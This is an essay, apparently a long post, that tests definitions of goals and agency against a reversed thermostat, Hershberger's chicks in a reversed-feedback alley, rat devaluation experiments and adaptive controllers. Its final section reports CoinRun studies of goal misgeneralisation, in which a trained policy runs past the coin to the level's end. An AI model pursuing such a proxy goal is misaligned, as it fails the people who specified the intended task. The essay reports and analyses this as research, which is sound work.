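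Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, though Rajcic and Søgaard concede that flaws in the classifiers may partly explain this. The result shows that a goal can be hard to find in the weights, but it doesn't show that there is none.

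Dennett argues that belief is perfectly objective, even though we can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance, because whether that strategy succeeds is a matter of fact. Kenton and colleagues could argue similarly that once someone has chosen the variables, whether the thermostat's rule changes when the heater does is independent of the observer.

Neither reply deals with cases where two descriptions succeed equally well, such as the reversed thermostat. "It wants 20 degrees and has the heater wrong" and "it wants to avoid 20 degrees" predict the same commands as long as the heater stays reversed. Their predictions would differ only if we changed what the commands do and let the system learn, but a fixed thermostat can't learn.

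Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions clearly. They propose putting systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing how behaviour develops under varying constraints. Such a simulation could change what a system's actions do.

The table shows what each account implies for the fixed thermostat. Most of the accounts do not discuss a reversed heater, so the last column applies their definitions to it.

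| Account | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation criterion, thermostat alone | No agent; goalless if only agents have goals | The same |
| MEG, heat pump with two commands | 0.69 for reaching 20, and equally for avoiding it | The same scores; fits capability failure and misdirected equally well |
| Signed MEG | 0.69 for reaching 20 | −0.69 for reaching 20 and 0.69 for avoiding it; misdirected |
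| Intentional stance (Dennett) | A very modest goal of 20 | Capability failure if we add a false belief; otherwise the design stance predicts better |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | On the knife edge | Still on the edge, with no clear preference between goals |
| Negative feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Goal of 20 | Goalless by the definition; capability failure if we follow their examples |
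| Compensation for disturbances (Sommerhoff, Nagel) | Goal of 20 | Goalless until someone restores the heater |
| Consistent interpretation (Biehl and Virgo) | Goal of 20 is consistent, and so are others | The same; capability failure if we keep the goal of 20 |
| Goals as a matter of fit (Rajcic and Søgaard) | No objective answer | No objective answer |

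## Do animals adapt when the effects of their actions are reversed?

In one experiment, most of the animals coped badly when the effects of their actions were reversed, even though an animal seems much better placed than a thermostat to adapt. It can see what happens when it moves, it can learn, and if it is hungry it has a strong incentive to try something else.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a long, narrow alley with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. Photocells followed the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the direction the chick walked. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. A chick that walked 1 centimetre towards the cup therefore ended up 1 centimetre further from it, and could reach the food only by walking away and letting the cup catch up.

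For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they had to walk further than usual but could still reach the food by walking towards it. If we describe the alley in the same way as the thermostat's heater, b was −1 for the first 20 chicks and 0.5 for the second 20. The second group shows whether a moving cup confuses chicks even when the sign of b stays the same.

For half of each group, only the cup moved. The other chicks stood on a mirrored floor inside a sliding box, so everything they could see moved with the cup. Each chick had 10 trials a day for 10 days, and each trial lasted up to a minute. The first trials started 7.6 centimetres from the cup. After four successes in a row, a chick moved on to a more distant starting point. The furthest of the four starting points required a walk of 53.3 centimetres.

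| What moved | Distance compared with the chick | Successful trials | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | twice as far | 22% | 52 seconds |
| Cup alone | twice as far | 35% | 48 seconds |
| Everything in view | half as far | 94% | 10 seconds |
| Cup alone | half as far | 99% | 4 seconds |

Every chick in the reversed groups did worse than every chick in the matching control group, even though the reversed chicks mostly had easier starts. The reversed chicks weren't slow or timid, and some chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell.

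On the last day, Hershberger switched off the tracking device and gave each chick 10 more trials with a stationary cup. All four groups now succeeded on 96 to 100% of trials, and the reversed chicks improved immediately. If the reversed chicks had learned a new way of walking to food, they should have made errors at first, as the driver would if someone secretly restored her steering. They behaved more like the thermostat, which would control the temperature again as soon as its heater was repaired.

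### Ways around the problem

Individual chicks varied widely around the group averages. When everything in view moved twice as far as the chick, five of the ten chicks never got beyond the first starting position. These five succeeded on only 9% of trials, and the more active ones repeatedly chased the cup to the end of the alley. Reaching the end turned off the light, and Hershberger then put the chick back at its start, up to five times in a single trial.

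But Chick No. 3, in the same group, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall, held its head high and sidestepped until it was level with a piece of glitter tape above the cup. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it stopped in the wrong place and looked at the cup, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger compares the chick to a typist with a wrongly labelled keyboard, who can type well without looking at the keys.

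Chick No. 6 also sidestepped, but the cup hit it several times and it became afraid of the cup. Under the reversal, fleeing failed as completely as approaching did, and the chick's attempts to flee kept carrying it past the cup to the far end of the alley.

The chicks for which only the cup moved found a different solution. The glitter tape on their alley wall stayed still and marked where chick and cup would meet. They learned to walk to the tape, turn around and eat, and nine of the ten managed this four times in a row from the furthest start. All of them then got worse, turning towards the cup before they reached the tape and then chasing it. Some pecked at the wall as they walked away, then suddenly turned and lunged at the cup.

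Hershberger concludes that the chicks at best reorganised their task rather than themselves. For example, a chick walking to the stationary tape was approaching a new target in its ordinary way. If "policy" means everything a chick does in the alley, the policies of Chick No. 3 and the tape-followers changed in response to the reversal, at least for a while. If it means only how a chick moves once it is heading for the cup, no chick's policy seems to have changed over 100 trials.

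### The right intention with the wrong sign

Hershberger designed the experiment to test William Powers's theory that organisms realise their intentions by using negative feedback to control their own perceptions. On this theory, a chick that wants food intends to see the cup loom larger. The difference between what it sees and what it intends to see drives its legs, which normally brings it closer to the cup. The chick chooses what to approach, but not which leg movements will get it there. In the reversed alley, the same movements make the cup look smaller, so the chick runs harder.

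On this reading, the chick has the right goal throughout but lacks the ability to achieve it. The theory correctly predicted that reversing the sign of an action's effect would be disastrous and that halving the effect would not. It also explains why Chick No. 3 did well only when it wasn't looking at the cup.

In Powers's theory, an organism could in principle recover if it lived long enough, because a process of reorganisation could make the feedback negative again. Hershberger saw no sign of reorganisation in his chicks, so his experiment supports Powers's account of the loop but gives no evidence that chicks can reorganise it.

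This reading is weakest in its use of the word "intention", because Hershberger infers what the chicks intended from what they approached. A sceptic could accept everything in the theory about loops and signs but doubt that a chick approaches a cup in order to eat, and say that the sight of food simply makes it walk forwards.

### A test for beliefs and a test for desires

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson drew that more sceptical conclusion. In a 1990 paper, they argued that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it rests on a belief about its result and a desire for that result. If the chicks had been walking to the cup because they believed that this would get them food, they should have learned to walk away instead. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defends this standard against criticism from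 Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff.

In the laboratory, experimenters test for the belief half of the standard by changing what the action does. They test for the desire half by changing how much the animal wants the result, usually by making a food unpleasant, which psychologists call outcome devaluation.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and in any given second a press has a 10% chance of producing a pellet. Experimenters can change this arrangement in several ways.

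| Arrangement | Chance of food with a press | Chance without a press | Does the rat like the food? | Is pressing worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 0% | yes | yes |
| Free food | 10% | 10% | yes | no |
| Omission | 0% | 10% | yes | no, it costs food |
| Devaluation | 10% | 0% | no | no |

These changes correspond closely to mechanism interventions in Kenton and colleagues' definition. Pressing the lever is the decision, the arrival of food is the outcome, and how good the food is to eat is the utility. Free food and omission both change the outcome's mechanism, as the ice under the mouse does. Omission is a sign reversal, and free food at this rate makes the lever as irrelevant as a disconnected heater. Devaluation changes the utility's mechanism but not the outcome's.

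*Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) describes experiments of both kinds by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla. They trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, using sugar solution and pellets. In one experiment, the researchers then also gave the rats one of the foods for free. The rats worked less at the action that earned this food and kept up the other. In another experiment, the researchers paired one food with a mild toxin after training, and the rats cut back only on the action that had earned it. A general loss of appetite or energy would have affected both actions, so the rats must have learned which action produced which food.

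The details of the test matter because acting from habit can look like acting from desire. Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from boxes in the 1890s, thought that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response without the animal learning that the response leads to the reward. A rat that learned only in this way would also eventually stop pressing a lever for a nasty food, since each unpleasant mouthful would weaken the habit. To rule out this explanation, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson let rats eat their fill of one food for an hour and then tested them on two levers that no longer delivered anything. The rats pressed less on the lever that had earned the food they were full of. They had received no new rewards or punishments for pressing, so they must have been using what they already knew about which lever earned which food.

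On this point, Heyes and Dickinson require more than Kenton and colleagues do. Thorndike's cat would presumably learn a new escape if someone changed the latch, so its policy would adapt to the effects of its actions. The cat would pass Kenton and colleagues' test because they allow a system to reach its new policy by any kind of learning, including trial and error. But on Thorndike's account, the cat never expects anything to happen when it pulls the string.

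de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, make a further distinction that helps to explain why an animal might pass one test and fail the other. Thinking of a goal may call to mind an action that has achieved it before, or an animal may start from the actions available and consider what each would produce. An animal that relied only on the first process would lose interest in an action when it lost interest in the food. But after a reversal, wanting the food could keep bringing back the action that used to work.

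### Why walking to food fails the test

Rats adjust their lever pressing when its effects change, but they don't adjust their approach to food in the same way. Blaisdell describes a 1979 experiment by Peter Holland in which a tone signalled food, but the food didn't arrive if the rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to approach the tray anyway. Psychologists call such a response Pavlovian because it depends on one event signalling another, not on what the response achieves.

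The philosopher Susan Hurley points out in *Making sense of animals* that approach nevertheless passes the other test, since rats become less inclined to approach a food as soon as experimenters have paired it with nausea. So approach depends on how much they value the food, but hardly at all on whether approaching gets it.

For a terminal edge, a response must be sensitive to value and must also disappear once the action has no effect. An experiment on newly hatched chicks suggests that their approach to signals of food and water is sensitive to value but would fail the second condition. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks throughout rearing, so the birds never got food or water by walking to it and pecking. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking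 movements at it, but they did not do so for a key that signalled sand.

If Hershberger's chicks were doing the same, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms would not label the chicks' approach to food a decision, which would match Heyes and Dickinson's view. Walking toward food usually brings a chick closer to it, so evolution could have built in the response without the chick needing any idea of what approaching does.

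Rats that have learned to dislike a food often keep pressing a lever for it until they have tasted it again. Similarly, Heyes and Dickinson note that making hungry rats thirsty changes how they work for sugar solution and pellets, but only if they have previously consumed both while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could easily conclude that the rats had no desire for either.

### Was 30 per cent good enough?

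Allen and Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation, since one can always blame a failure to adapt on some other belief or on the experimenter's choice of conditions. They also thought that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson accept the logical point but argue that some conditions must lead us to give up an intentional explanation. Otherwise we might have to say that a sunflower turns because it wants the sun. They add that well-adapted behaviour will look rational in an animal's natural surroundings whether or not the animal has any beliefs, so experimenters have to test animals where the usual relations between actions and effects no longer hold.

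The chicks reached the cup on about 30% of trials. Allen and Bekoff also suggested that this may have been often enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup leads to food, since many people keep fishing with a lower success rate.

Heyes and Dickinson reply that behaviour under omission tends to cycle in a way that a rational belief can't explain. They show data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. This brought the food back, which made the signal attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it was trying to get food, it should have learned from the food's return not to peck.

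One pigeon is weak evidence about chicks, but Hershberger's results raise a more direct problem for Allen and Bekoff. The cup moved twice as far as the chick, so a chick could get only an occasional beakful by walking towards it. The successes came mainly from chicks that walked away or ignored the cup. Chick No. 3 alone accounts for about a quarter of the successes in its group, and the five chicks that mostly chased the cup succeeded on 9% of trials. The 30% therefore measures how often the chicks got food without chasing the cup. The tape-followers' later decline also resembles the pigeon's cycle, since they started chasing the cup again after walking away had repeatedly brought them food.

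The chicks had some reason to keep walking toward the cup. The cup in a chick's home cage stayed still, as did the cup in the alley when the chick ate from it before each day's trials. A belief that walking to food gets you food would have been true everywhere except during the trials. But a chick that could revise this belief had 10 days to learn that the trials were different, and whenever it turned away from the cup, it could have seen the cup follow.

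Allen himself has suggested another mark of a mind: the ability to treat one's own perceptions as misleading. A thermostat can't do this. Allen (2001) explains in *Intentionality* that if someone bends its temperature-sensing coil by hand, it responds as if the room had changed. Chick No. 3 learned to ignore a sight that misled it, but it may only have acquired a useful habit of looking elsewhere, since it never learned to look at the cup and correct for the reversal.

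The choice between the two readings also depends on what would count as a mistake. Hurley argues that, given only a thermostat's dispositions, it makes no sense to say that it is pursuing one target badly rather than another target well. She thinks that a more flexible system, with a history or surroundings that give it a function, can make real mistakes. The case that the chicks can make mistakes is stronger than it is for the thermostat, because they ate whenever they got the chance and several found unusual routes to the same cup. It is therefore reasonable to say that the chicks wanted food, while still doubting that they chose each step towards the cup as a means of getting it.

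### Rotated eyes and upside-down views

Other animals had trouble with a reversed feedback loop before Hershberger's chicks did. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry surgically rotated the eyes of newts and frogs by 180 degrees. When he held food above them, they struck downwards, and they didn't correct the error with practice. Rotating the eyes changes how the animal's view depends on the world, rather than the effects of its movements, but it still reverses the sign of the loop.

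Hershberger thought such experiments were weak evidence for Powers's view because they involved reflexes and altered the animals' bodies. So he chose behaviour that at least looked purposeful, and he left the chicks intact and reversed how their surroundings responded to their movements. If Heyes and Dickinson are right about approach, however, the chicks' behaviour was more like the reflexes of Sperry's frogs than he supposed.

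People can adapt much better. For eight days in the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens during waking hours that turned his view upside down. At first he reached in the wrong direction, but with practice most of his movements came out right. The operators whom Weir and Phatak modelled needed only seconds to adapt to a reversed control stick. But people have automatic responses too, and Hershberger cites human cases of runaway behaviour alongside those in insects and fish. *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reviews evidence that humans and rodents share two learning processes, one for the consequences of actions and one for habits, which depend on corresponding brain networks. A single animal can therefore pass the test with one response and fail it with another, as rats do when they pass by pressing a lever but fail by walking to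 a food tray.

The comparison between chicks and people is also unfair in one respect, because Stratton was an adult who knew what the lens did, while Hershberger's chicks were only four days old when training began. The chicks also lived in small cages that were dark for 55 minutes of every hour. Hershberger claims only that reversing the feedback can disable a naive organism, and an older bird with more experience of walking might have reached the cup.

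## Where is the line between a fixed controller and an adapting one?

Whether Hershberger's Chick No. 3 changed its policy depended on how much of its behaviour we counted as policy. This problem is worse with machines, because we can write down everything a machine will ever do as a single rule.

Suppose a thermostat is programmed to swap its "on" and "off" commands if the room gets colder after each of three calls for heat. After the swap, someone who watches its response to each reading would say that its policy changed, since it used to switch the machine on below 20 degrees and now switches it on above 20. But its program is the same, because it included the instruction to swap from the start. A single rule that takes all the past readings and commands as its input describes the thermostat's behavior both before and after the swap.

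Any learning algorithm is also a fixed rule for turning past experience into present action. So if a policy can take the whole past as its input, no machine ever changes its policy, and none counts as an agent under the adaptation criterion. If a policy is only the response to the latest reading, many devices change their policies, including some that seem no more purposeful than an ordinary thermostat.

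Engineers also have trouble defining an adaptive controller. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) remark that the question is as old as the term "adaptive control". They pragmatically define an adaptive controller as a nonlinear feedback rule designed for a whole class of processes, whereas an ordinary linear controller is designed for one. By this definition, an adaptive controller also follows a fixed rule.

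### A fixed rule that copes with either sign

Classical work on adaptive control assumed that the engineer knew which way the controller's actions pushed the process. In 1983 the control theorist A. S. Morse conjectured that no controller with a single internal variable could work without this knowledge, even for the simplest processes. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum published a counterexample in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983).

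The process is

x′ = ax + qu,

where x is the error, x′ is its rate of change and u is the controller's command. The number a is positive, so the error grows if nobody acts, much as a broom balanced on end tips faster the further it leans. The number q sets the strength and direction of the command's effect, and the controller has no information about either.

Nussbaum's controller has an internal variable k, which changes at the rate x(k² + 1), and it multiplies the error by a gain that depends on k. A later controller of the same type, which Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, credit to Mudgett and Morse, is easier to follow:

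z′ = x², u = (z² cos z) × x.

The internal variable z adds up the squared error, so it rises until the error disappears. As z rises, the cosine swings between positive and negative, and the factor z² makes each swing larger. The controller therefore keeps reversing direction, pushing harder each time, until a push brings the error to zero. Then z stops rising, so the multiplier stays at the value that worked.

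We can check that some push always works. The quantity x² changes at the rate 2x²(a + qz² cos z), while z changes at the rate x². Dividing the first rate by the second shows how x² changes as z rises, and adding up these changes from z = 0 gives

x² = x₀² + 2az + 2q(z² sin z + 2z cos z − 2 sin z),

where x₀ is the initial error. For large z, the term with z² sin z dominates, and it swings further and further above and below zero whether q is positive or negative. So the right-hand side must eventually reach zero. Since x² can't be negative, z can't pass that point, and the error dies away as z approaches it.

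| With a = 1 and an initial error of 1 | q = 1 | q = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Final value of z | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Final multiplier | −7.4 | 37 |

When q = −1, the controller's first push has the right sign but is too weak. The second has the wrong sign and drives the error up to 7.1, and the third brings it down. The same pair of equations produces both columns, but the resulting rules for turning the current error into a command have opposite signs.

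This method of search has drawbacks. Brogliato (1992) calls the behaviour of such schemes before they settle "quite violent". In a simulation by Fu and Barmish, a more general controller by Mårtensson let the error rise from 1 to 300,000 before bringing it under control. Even small, persistent measurement noise keeps adding to z, so the multiplier keeps swinging and can make a well-controlled process unstable again. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters found that these bursts don't occur if the internal variable adds up the error itself instead of its square, because positive and negative disturbances can then cancel.

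### The homeostat

In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from a reversed connection by changing its own wiring. He describes it in a chapter of *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, in *The Homeostat*). The machine has four units, each with a magnet that currents from the other units can turn. According to a summary of the book by Strix Research, each current first passes through one component that sets its direction and another that sets its strength. Some settings make the magnets return to the centre after a push, and others make them keep moving until they reach their limits.

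With all its settings fixed by hand, the homeostat is no more adaptive than a thermostat. Ashby then used stepping switches to control some of the settings. When a unit's magnet leaves its permitted range, the unit's switch steps through settings until the magnet stays in range.

In one demonstration, Ashby connected three units in a ring. Unit 1 drove unit 2 through a stepping switch, unit 2 drove unit 3 through a connection that the operator could reverse, and unit 3 drove unit 1 in the opposite direction. A downward push on unit 1 therefore travelled around the ring and pushed it back up. The operator then reversed the connection from unit 2 to unit 3, so that a push on unit 1 came back in the same direction. According to Strix Research, the ring became unstable, and the switch stepped until it reached a setting that made the ring stable again. That setting must have reversed the connection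 from unit 1 to unit 2, because after one link is reversed, the loop needs a second reversal to oppose disturbances again. The switch reached this setting only by moving on from settings that failed, without calculating the reversal or locating the fault.

Fu and Barmish's own controller searches in a similar way, but through a list of gains prepared in advance. It tries the first gain for a set time, moves to the next if the measured output hasn't shrunk enough, and makes only a finite number of switches. To guarantee that the list contains a gain that works, the designer has to know roughly which processes the controller might be used on.

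Di Paolo (2006) notes in a lecture that we can describe the homeostat in two ways. We can treat it as one regulator that copes with two types of disturbance, such as a push on a magnet and a reversed connection. We can also treat it as a simpler regulator that copes with pushes and reorganises itself when a connection is reversed, in which case we can say it has learned. He traces the ambiguity to the difference in timescales and to the choice of which quantities to call variables and which to call parameters. For example, a switch setting can be treated as a parameter over a second but as a variable over an hour.

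### The controller that seems to adapt

A proportional-integral controller is much more common and also changes its response over time. Its command is k × error + s, where s is a running total that grows by a fraction of the error at each step. Adding s is the standard way to remove the shortfall that the open window caused for the purely proportional controller.

Suppose k = 0.5, the sum grows by 0.1 times the error, and the window still cools the room by 1 degree per step. With a heater of strength b = 1, the controller settles at 20 degrees with s = 1, just enough to offset the window. If the heater weakens to b = 0.5, the room drifts about 1.2 degrees too cold. The errors build up in s until it reaches 2, and the room returns to 20. When the error is zero, the controller now sends a command of 2 instead of 1. So its rule for turning the current error into a command has changed in response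 to a change in what its commands do, and the change suits the weaker heater.

That fails the second condition for a terminal edge, even though it looks like adaptation. The condition requires the response to disappear when the command no longer affects anything. If an experimenter disconnects the heater and holds the room at 18 degrees by other means, the error is 2 at every step, so s rises by 0.2 per step for as long as the experiment lasts. If the experimenter holds the room at 22 instead, s falls just as fast. The controller's rule still depends on the temperature when its commands can't change the temperature, so its response is not for the sake of an effect.

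Reversing the heater leads to the same conclusion more starkly. If b changes from 1 to −1 while the window is open, the room is 19.6 degrees too cold after four steps, compared with 16.3 degrees if the sum had been frozen at 1. So updating the sum, which compensated for the weaker heater, makes the room colder when the heater is reversed.

The stored sum also complicates using the undoing of a reversal to tell the driver from the thermostat, a test in which only the driver should make errors at first. If someone repairs the heater after those four steps, the proportional-integral controller overshoots by about 6 degrees, because its sum has reached 4.7 and takes time to fall. Errors after a restoration show that a system has stored something, but not necessarily a rule suited to the reversed conditions.

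### What happens when the commands do nothing

Nussbaum-type controllers fail the same condition. If the experimenter disconnects the command and holds the error at 1, z rises steadily and the multiplier keeps swinging between positive and negative. With an error of 2, z rises four times as fast, so the controller's rule at any moment depends on an error that it can't influence. The homeostat fails the condition too. If someone holds a magnet out of range, its switch keeps stepping, even if no setting can have any effect.

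These devices break Kenton and colleagues' rule about ties because they keep switching between equally good policies. Read strictly, the definition therefore puts a Nussbaum-type controller in the same class as a proportional-integral controller, although the Nussbaum-type controller can recover from a sign reversal and the proportional-integral controller makes the resulting error worse.

| Device | Does its response to the current reading change? | Does this help after a sign reversal? | Does it keep changing when disconnected? |
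|---|---|---|---|
| On/off thermostat | no | no | no |
| Proportional-integral controller | yes | no, it makes things worse | yes |
| Nussbaum-type controller | yes | yes | yes |
| Homeostat | yes | yes, if the switch reaches a stable setting | yes |
| Ideal self-correcting thermostat | yes | yes | no |

I think this counts against applying the second condition so strictly. If a driver's steering wheel came loose, she would probably turn it harder, then try the other way, and what she tried would depend on how the car was drifting. Nobody would conclude that she had never been steering to control where the car went.

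A defender of the condition can reply that Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has settled. The driver would eventually notice that the wheel did nothing and stop turning it, but the Nussbaum-type controller would continue indefinitely, because z records only the size of the error and not the effect of the commands. The ideal thermostat passes because it compares its commands with their results and returns to a default rule when they have no effect. So the strict condition identifies a real ability, but a device can recover from a reversal without it.

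### Adjusting to the strength but not the sign

A system may also adapt to some changes in the effects of its actions but not to others. Suppose a proportional controller measures how much the room's temperature moves after each command, ignores the direction, and sets its gain to 0.5 divided by that amount. If it detects no effect, it uses a gain of 0.5.

This controller and a fixed one with k = 0.5 behave identically with the original heater. If the heater becomes five times as strong, the fixed controller makes the room swing further and further above and below the target temperature, because each error is −1.5 times the last. The self-adjusting controller lowers its gain to 0.1, so the error halves at each step as before. But if the heater is reversed at its original strength, the self-adjusting controller keeps its gain at 0.5, and the temperature moves further from the target at each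 step, as it does with the fixed controller.

The controller's gain changes when b goes from 1 to 5, which is enough for Algorithm 1 to draw an arrow. The controller stops adjusting when the heater is disconnected, so the arrow can be terminal, and the algorithms then label the command a decision and the temperature a utility. The controller's failure under reversal doesn't remove the arrow. One successful adaptation can therefore be enough for agency, provided that the response disappears whenever the command has no effect.

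The adaptation criterion then classifies the two controllers differently, even though they have the same gain, commands and runaway temperatures in the reversed room. They differ only in what they would have done with a stronger heater. The self-adjusting controller has a goal it can't reach, which is a capability failure. If only agents have goals, the fixed controller has no goal to fail at.

We judge people in the same way. Someone who adjusts at once to a heavier car but never learns to drive with reversed steering is still trying to get somewhere. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't an agent. An experimenter who reversed only the sign would wrongly conclude that the self-adjusting controller isn't one. To rule out agency, the experimenter must either test a wide range of changes or know how the device works, as we do for the on/off thermostat.

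The theorem assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, so it doesn't guarantee the right labels for systems that adapt to only some changes. For these systems, a list of the changes they adapt to is more informative than the word "agent".

### How long is a round?

Kenton and colleagues offer a way to decide what counts as a policy. In their example of a gambler who plays the same machine twice, they merge the odds of both rounds into one variable and the gambler's rules for playing each round into another. The experimenter sets the odds in both rounds but observes only the rule the gambler uses in the second, after one round with the new odds.

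This construction separates ordinary variables from mechanisms without appealing to intuition. An ordinary variable describes what happens within a round, and a mechanism describes how things work throughout the round. But someone still has to decide where one round ends and the next begins.

Suppose a Nussbaum-type controller runs for an hour, divided into rounds of a tenth of a second. The value of z carries over from round to round, so the multiplier in later rounds depends on the sign of q, and there is an arrow from the process to the rule. Now suppose that each round is a complete run, and somebody resets z to zero before the next one. Every run starts with the same rule, so there is no arrow. The same controller is adaptive over tenths of a second and fixed over runs. A language model that adapts within a conversation, but starts the next one with the same weights and no memory of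 the last, poses the same problem.

The choice of round length matters less for people because nobody resets them between rounds, so they retain something whether a round lasts a second or a day. Weir and Phatak's operators needed about 3 seconds to master a reversed control, and they would presumably have remembered something about it in the next session.

Short rounds also have a problem. Roman Leventov, commenting on the group's online summary, pointed out that the repeated-rounds picture keeps the policy constant within a round. He considered this assumption dangerous for agents that can reflect, because a person can abandon a whole policy after a single event. Other people may expect this and plan for it. A model would then need arrows from particular events to policies within the same round, so it would no longer keep events and policies neatly separate.

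### Who decides which variables are mechanisms?

The reader who asked about the spinal reflex also objected more generally that the definition works well on diagrams already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come divided this way. To apply the definition to an ant or a reflex, someone has to decide what counts as its policy and whether anything inside it represents its influence on the world. The reader thought the clear definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division and pointed to the gambler construction as a natural way to obtain it.

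That answer works well for board games, training runs and laboratory trials, which have obvious rounds. It is less helpful for a controller that runs continuously, because whether the controller counts as adapting can depend on how long a round is taken to be.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the verdict depends on the modeller's labels, which raises the same issue. In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and walks towards it, so the cheese's position is an ordinary variable with an ordinary arrow to the mouse's choice. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the mouse can't see the cheese but learns over many runs where it usually is, so the arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. MacDermott and colleagues regard the causal structure as the same in both cases.

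A mouse that learns from a hundred runs is also responding to something it observed, namely the record of those runs. If we count that record as one long observation, its learning is a fixed response, like the other mouse's reaction to the sight of cheese. We then can't distinguish the two mice by saying that one looks and the other learns. So the objection about labels and the difficulty about fixed rules are the same problem.

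Kenton and colleagues accept part of this, as their thermometer example shows, and they add that how finely the modeller divides the variables may affect whether the algorithms find any agents. They also advise including a variable or mechanism only if it is fully clear how to measure it and intervene on it. Leventov argued that this advice rules out more than they acknowledge. In his view, if nobody can intervene on a supposed mechanism, or observe it apart from the behaviour it is meant to explain, the modeller has imagined it.

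Everitt defends the work more broadly by saying that its main value is in clarifying concepts. He argues that influence, incentives and agency all depend on ideas about cause and effect, and that causal diagrams make informal arguments about them precise by making their assumptions explicit. One reader replied that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems, and Everitt conceded that he had slightly overstated his point.

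This defence works for the cases in this section. The definition doesn't settle whether a Nussbaum-type controller adapts, but two people who disagree can use it to check whether they are assuming rounds of different lengths, and to work out which experiment would answer each version of the question. It is less useful to someone who needs a single verdict on a particular machine, because they must first choose a timescale and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. This problem doesn't arise for the on/off thermostat, which responds to a reading the same way after a second or a year. Its response therefore doesn't adapt on any timescale, unless the system includes somebody who can redesign it.

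## If a trained policy is frozen, can it pursue the wrong goal?

A trained system can keep its skills in a new setting and use them for something its makers never intended. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and in the best-known example the policy had already stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues hold that a frozen policy is in general not an agent. If only agents have goals, such a policy has no goal and so cannot pursue the wrong one.

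The two views come partly from the same researchers. Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, the first two names on *Discovering Agents*, also co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which gives a widely cited definition of the failure.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. It received only the current screen as input and had no memory of earlier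 ones.

The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The character generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

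The character might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be, rather than just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

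### What makes it a goal?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in a new setting and its behaviour there is more probable for an agent optimising some reward than for a device following some rule.

They tested this definition on paths they generated in a 20 by 20 grid. One set took the shortest route from a random start to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculated probability that an agent had produced them was 0.9999. Another set imitated a policy that had memorized only one route. These paths wandered at random unless they crossed that route, and their probability was 0.0674. They didn't calculate the probability for the CoinRun network, and they say the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A policy that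 always takes the shortest route to one fixed square is a fixed rule, so this definition assigns a goal to something that fails the adaptation criterion.

Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task in a new setting if people could quickly tune it to do the task there. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in this sense, fails to do it, and behaves consistently with some other goal. The model needn't represent that goal internally. Shah and colleagues also reproduced the CoinRun result with a network that had memory.

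This explains how Kenton and Kumar could co-author both papers. In one paper, a goal is something a policy's behaviour fits, while in the other it is something a system would change its policy to achieve. A frozen policy can easily have a goal in the first sense but not the second.

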